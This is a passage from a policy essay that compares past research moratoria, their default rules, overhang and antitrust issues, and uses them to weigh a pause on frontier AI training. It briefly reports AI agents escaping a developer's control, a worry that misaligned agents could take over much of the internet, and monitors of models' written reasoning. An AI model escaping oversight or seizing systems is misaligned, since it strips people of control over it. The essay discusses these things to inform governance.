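The table leaves out suspensions that applied to a single company, human cloning (where several pauses overlapped), and the federal suspension of virus research that began in 2025 and has not ended.

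Five of the nine pauses where the activity would stay prohibited by default led to binding rules, compared with one of the seven where it would become legal again. The difference was similar for having a rule-writer: five of the eight pauses with one led to binding rules, compared with one of the eight without. Coverage made almost no difference to whether binding rules followed (four of ten against two of six), but it does affect how much good the rules do. The rules on fetal and virus research, for example, never applied to privately funded laboratories.

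Four pauses had all three features. Two, on recombinant DNA and European crops, produced binding rules. The pause in New York schools became a ban on facial recognition, and the whaling moratorium is still in force after forty years. A pause designed as the argument recommends may therefore never end, which only some of its supporters would welcome.

These differences could easily be due to chance. If the six endings in binding rules were spread at random across the sixteen cases, at least five would fall among the nine with a default of prohibition about 12 percent of the time. Some of the coding is also debatable. Nobody could have stopped a scientist from resuming recombinant DNA work in 1974, so a skeptic could count that case as allowed by default. Binding rules would then have followed in four of the eight cases with a default of prohibition and two of the other eight. At least four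 of the six would fall in the prohibition group by chance about 30 percent of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the cases are not a random sample.

A more serious problem with applying this to AI is that three of the five successes under a default of prohibition worked through federal research money. Frontier AI companies mostly raise their money from investors and customers, so the relevant successes are those that bound people directly by law. Two of the nine pauses with a default of prohibition succeeded this way (European crops and Virginia's police), as did one of the other seven (Cambridge), so the two groups barely differ.

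### What else could explain the endings

Public alarm seems to matter more for starting a pause than for ending one, though it might explain both the pause and the rules that follow. Swiss voters distrusted modified crops for two decades and got extensions of the moratorium. Amazon paused sales of facial recognition software to police during mass protests, but Congress passed no law regulating it. NIH, by contrast, issued and kept its recombinant DNA guidelines while most scientists grew less worried.

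Organized interests are a better rival explanation. As the contrast between European and Swiss crops suggests, rules usually came where an influential group badly wanted the activity back. This is compatible with the explanation about defaults, since a default of prohibition gives such a group a reason to accept rules. AI companies are about as influential as any group in the table, so a default of prohibition would put heavy pressure on officials to write rules and on Congress to repeal the pause.

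Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Legislators who lack the support to pass an open-ended ban may have to accept an end date to get anything passed. A California committee, for example, cut a proposed ten-year ban on facial recognition to three years. If end dates are mostly a sign of weak support, writing a stricter default into a bill would not increase that support and might prevent the bill from passing. The best evidence against this explanation is the split outcome in Virginia in July 2026, but that shows only that defaults matter when nobody acts.

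Insiders controlled some of the pauses, including those of 1974 and 2012, which scientists both started and ended. Insider control helped produce rules quickly in the 1974 case, when NIH's committee adopted interim rules within a day of the end of the Asilomar conference. It also narrowed the questions people asked. But getting rules does not seem to have depended on insider control, because Cambridge put outsiders in charge and adopted much the same safety rules, backed by fines.

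The sample is also hand-picked, and the direction of the bias is unclear. It omits local pauses that lapsed unnoticed, which makes pauses look more productive than they are. But it also omits technologies that people gave up without any formal pause. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the dangerous weapons that arrived and forget the ones that nobody built. For instance, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Such cases are evidence that restraint can last, but they are little evidence of whether a temporary stop leads to rules.

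Experience with sunset clauses, which end a law automatically on a set date, is also mixed. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but it renewed the main expiring surveillance powers of the Patriot Act several times before they lapsed in 2020. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger expects that temporary bans will generally be renewed, because the coalition that won the ban usually still exists when the ban is about to expire and now has the status quo on its side, while the industry has less money and influence than before.

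The table supports this only in part. Of the seven pauses that would have left the activity legal when they expired, officials or companies extended three, two lapsed quietly, one led to rules and one became a ban. Heninger's point about a weakened industry also fits AI poorly. Companies could keep selling existing models during a training pause, so they would probably still be rich when the pause came up for renewal.

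### How far frontier AI resembles the older cases

A pause on frontier AI would be easier to monitor than most earlier moratoria. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which inspectors could find. In 1974 any well-equipped laboratory could splice genes, and nobody checked whether it did.

Some of the information that inspectors would need is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The last would be the most useful for checking a training pause, because a company that had stopped training would have moved its chips to other work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has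 also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) models this on the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Voluntary access is a weak basis for enforcement because the company can withdraw it, but a law could make it compulsory.

The commercial stakes make AI a much harder case. Maas found that developers were more likely to hold back when a technology took a long time to build and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are absent or weaker for AI, where companies can start earning money from each new model within weeks.

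AI also changes faster than officials usually write rules. NIH took almost two years from the 1974 letter to produce its guidelines, and HHS took more than three to replace its funding pause with a review process. Amodei argues that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet. If that is even roughly right, rules that take two years to write would come too late without a pause, and during a pause officials would be writing them for models that nobody had built yet.

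A national pause would not bind developers abroad. This matters more for AI than for facial recognition or fracking, because one company or country that kept going could build the dangerous system by itself. Amodei proposes slowing down at home while restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This lead supports a short pause better than a long one, because it shrinks for as long as the pause lasts.

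### No agreed test for resuming

A pause that stays in force by default needs a condition for ending it. The Asilomar scientists could at least match each experiment to a level of containment. AI developers have no comparable system, though several have begun to discuss one.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits". According to the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea and suggested that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's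 own abilities grew.

The limits would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

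Davidmanheim points out that figures for loss per token are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that loss per token must not fall below 0.70 would then allow the first model but not the second. Measuring loss per character would fix this, provided that everyone used the same test passages.

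A larger problem with capping perplexity is that models can improve a great deal without a change in it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at a fixed perplexity, reasoning models anyone can download improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if companies under a cap put all their effort into other methods.

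Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a cap on loss alone would leave companies the kind of room for progress that Ivanov measured.

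Even a perfect capability measure would determine only when developers have to stop. To let them resume, somebody has to judge whether they can monitor the next model, and the proposals are much vaguer about that. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had similar gaps, but its signatories asked for a committee and a meeting to fill them.

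### The overhang argument

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a temporary pause because they think it would make later progress more sudden. While training is stopped, chips keep improving and researchers keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers use the better chips and new ideas all at once. This stored-up potential is called an overhang.

Suppose that during a one-year pause, chips start to offer 40 percent more computing per dollar, researchers learn to train models twice as efficiently, and a company doubles its spending on chips. The company's first training run after the pause would in effect be 1.4 × 2 × 2 = 5.6 times as large as its last one before. Without the pause, the company might have reached that size in several steps, giving safety researchers a chance to study the models in between and the public time to get used to each one. If the pause also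 stopped research on training methods, the run would be only 2.8 times as large, but such a pause would be much harder to enforce.

Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies, in the form of steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The search covered 135 entries in a database of technological performance and 21 case studies of sudden progress, several hundred graphs in all.

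The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War drew industry elsewhere, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once a jet car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

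Fiber-optic cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation needed three design changes at once, while earlier ones had usually needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Alcohol is the clearest case of an industry that the United States banned and later legalized. Heninger could not find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices fell suddenly.

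Heninger concluded that overhang is at least uncommon and gave several possible reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return quickly. When the paused technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs also improve more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a pause on AI would slow their improvement.

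These reasons apply much better to a long or uncertain ban than to a one-year pause with a known end date. Few investors would abandon AI over a twelve-month delay, and engineers would have little reason to change careers. Demand for chips might barely fall, because companies need them to run the models they already sell. AI can now do some of the research itself, so ideas could accumulate faster than they did in older technologies.

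The search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most of those technologies never went through a pause with an outside cause and so could not have shown an overhang. Land speed records did go through such a pause, and they grew faster after it than before. The post also describes the 1974 pause as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments, but the pause covered only two types. This error does not weaken Heninger's point, because the rules that followed covered more of the research than the pause had.

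Some overhang therefore seems fairly likely after a short training pause, although nobody can estimate its size from these cases. Lawmakers could reduce it by limiting how much larger each new training run may be than the last. They would need that rule ready before the pause ended, which is one more reason to worry about pauses that expire before the rules are finished.

### Who could impose a pause and end it

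Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it came out. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, that called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

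The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their complaint is about rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

Public praise for an essay seems like weak evidence of an illegal agreement. But the common limits that OpenAI proposed two months later would be an explicit agreement between competitors, and the lawsuit gives their lawyers reason to worry about signing one. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver. Without one, each company can legally stop only on its own, as OpenAI did in September. Fortune reported late that month that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped again,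 so whatever it changed after the first escape was evidently not enough.

There are also good reasons for someone other than the companies to make the decision and set the terms, even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead.

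The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On September 29 the heads of the main companies met President Trump at the White House and signed an accord on what it called "Super Intelligence". They committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

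The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed that officials can act quickly. But the order behind it restricted access to finished models, and its legal basis was doubtful, so it would be a poor foundation for stopping training at every company for a year.

Congress clearly could provide the authority, and two very different ideas are in circulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei does not want the law to include a full stop, but wants it to be a minimum that states could exceed, so a state might still impose its own pause.

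Legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented the bill as progressives drawing a line at one type of AI while others were calling for a pause on the most advanced development. A permanent ban has no built-in end, so developers could resume only if Congress changed the law.

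International authority to require a pause is further off. Altman has urged the UN Security Council to support shared standards for frontier AI, and the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help two governments that had already agreed to pause, but it would not oblige either to pause.

### One pause with two defaults

Much would depend on a single clause, as an example shows. Suppose that, starting July 1, 2027, Congress bars American companies from training any model with more computing power than was used for the largest one so far. Congress intends the pause to last one year. It gives a federal office until March 31, 2028, to write safety rules and a test that companies must pass before a larger training run. The office falls behind, as most such offices have, and will not finish until the end of December 2028.

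In one draft, the whole act expires on June 30, 2028. By that spring, the companies have bought more chips and planned their next training runs. Extending the pause requires getting a bill through both chambers and past the president, and the companies need to block it at only one of those steps. If the extension fails, several companies start training on July 1, each with a year of accumulated gains. The office's legal power to issue rules expires with the act. When it finishes its draft rules in December, they are useful only if Congress passes another law, which companies with new models on the market have strong reason to oppose.

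In the other draft, training stays forbidden until the rules take effect. The companies now want the office to finish the rules, and they will probably push for loose ones, as the agenda-setter model predicts. Training stays stopped for another six months after June 30, then resumes for companies that pass the test. By then, developers abroad have had eighteen months to catch up. If Congress cuts the office's budget or the office's director prefers to keep training stopped, the delay could last for years, as it did for embryo research.

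Which draft is better depends on whether six months of training without rules would do more harm than six more months of waiting. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic would clearly prefer the draft that risks a longer wait, while someone who thinks the main danger is a foreign rival would clearly prefer the one that risks training without rules.

A third draft could limit both kinds of failure. Training would still be forbidden on June 30, but an outside panel would have to choose between two options within sixty days. It could extend the pause once, for a fixed period and with published reasons, or allow runs up to twice the size of the previous largest, with evaluators present. Under the second option, a company with 5.6 times its old effective computing power would need at least three runs to use all of it, and evaluators could examine the model after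 each one. The panel could still make a bad decision.

### Halting indefinitely, or not pausing at all

People who favor an indefinite halt think any end date is arbitrary. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, a year may not be long enough to learn, and a pause that ends anyway leaves the danger unchanged. A fixed date also encourages companies to wait for the pause to end, and it creates the overhang problem. A halt that lasts until developers can show that the next system is safe puts the burden of proof on them. Altman and Brockman accept part of this reasoning, since they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Anyone who believes that should be willing to accept a halt with no end date.

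Such halts have lasted for decades, but mostly where few powerful people wanted the activity back. Norway and Japan could keep hunting whales without ruining the whaling moratorium for everyone else, because killing a few hundred whales does not endanger other countries. A single country that kept building more capable AI could defeat the purpose of a halt, so an AI halt would need wider coverage than almost any in the table, and would have to last longer and withstand much richer opponents.

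Opponents of any pause first point to what people would lose. Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, more people would die this way with every year of delay, though nobody could name them. Amodei also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

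Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, objects to the strategy of keeping dangerous AI out of the world. He argues that it concentrates power in a few companies and governments and makes shocks more sudden when they come. He would rather strengthen what helps a society absorb shocks, such as a free press and fair labor markets. His argument resembles the overhang argument, but it also applies to permanent restrictions, because a society that has never dealt with minor AI accidents may handle a major one badly.

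These objections are stronger against a long halt than against a one-year pause. Amodei wants extra time and thinks that a year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the risks from the weaker models of that time, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine". That is a good argument for stopping at today's models and studying them, although Amodei prefers to slow down without stopping.

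The record also gives opponents some support, because governments often write rules without a pause. Supporters tend to overlook this. Loudoun County tightened its data-center zoning while developers kept applying. Pennsylvania passed its driverless-car law because companies could not legally remove the driver until it did. Congress could create similar pressure by requiring a licence for very large training runs from some future date. Companies that could qualify by then would never have to stop, but for any that could not, the law would act as a pause with no end date.
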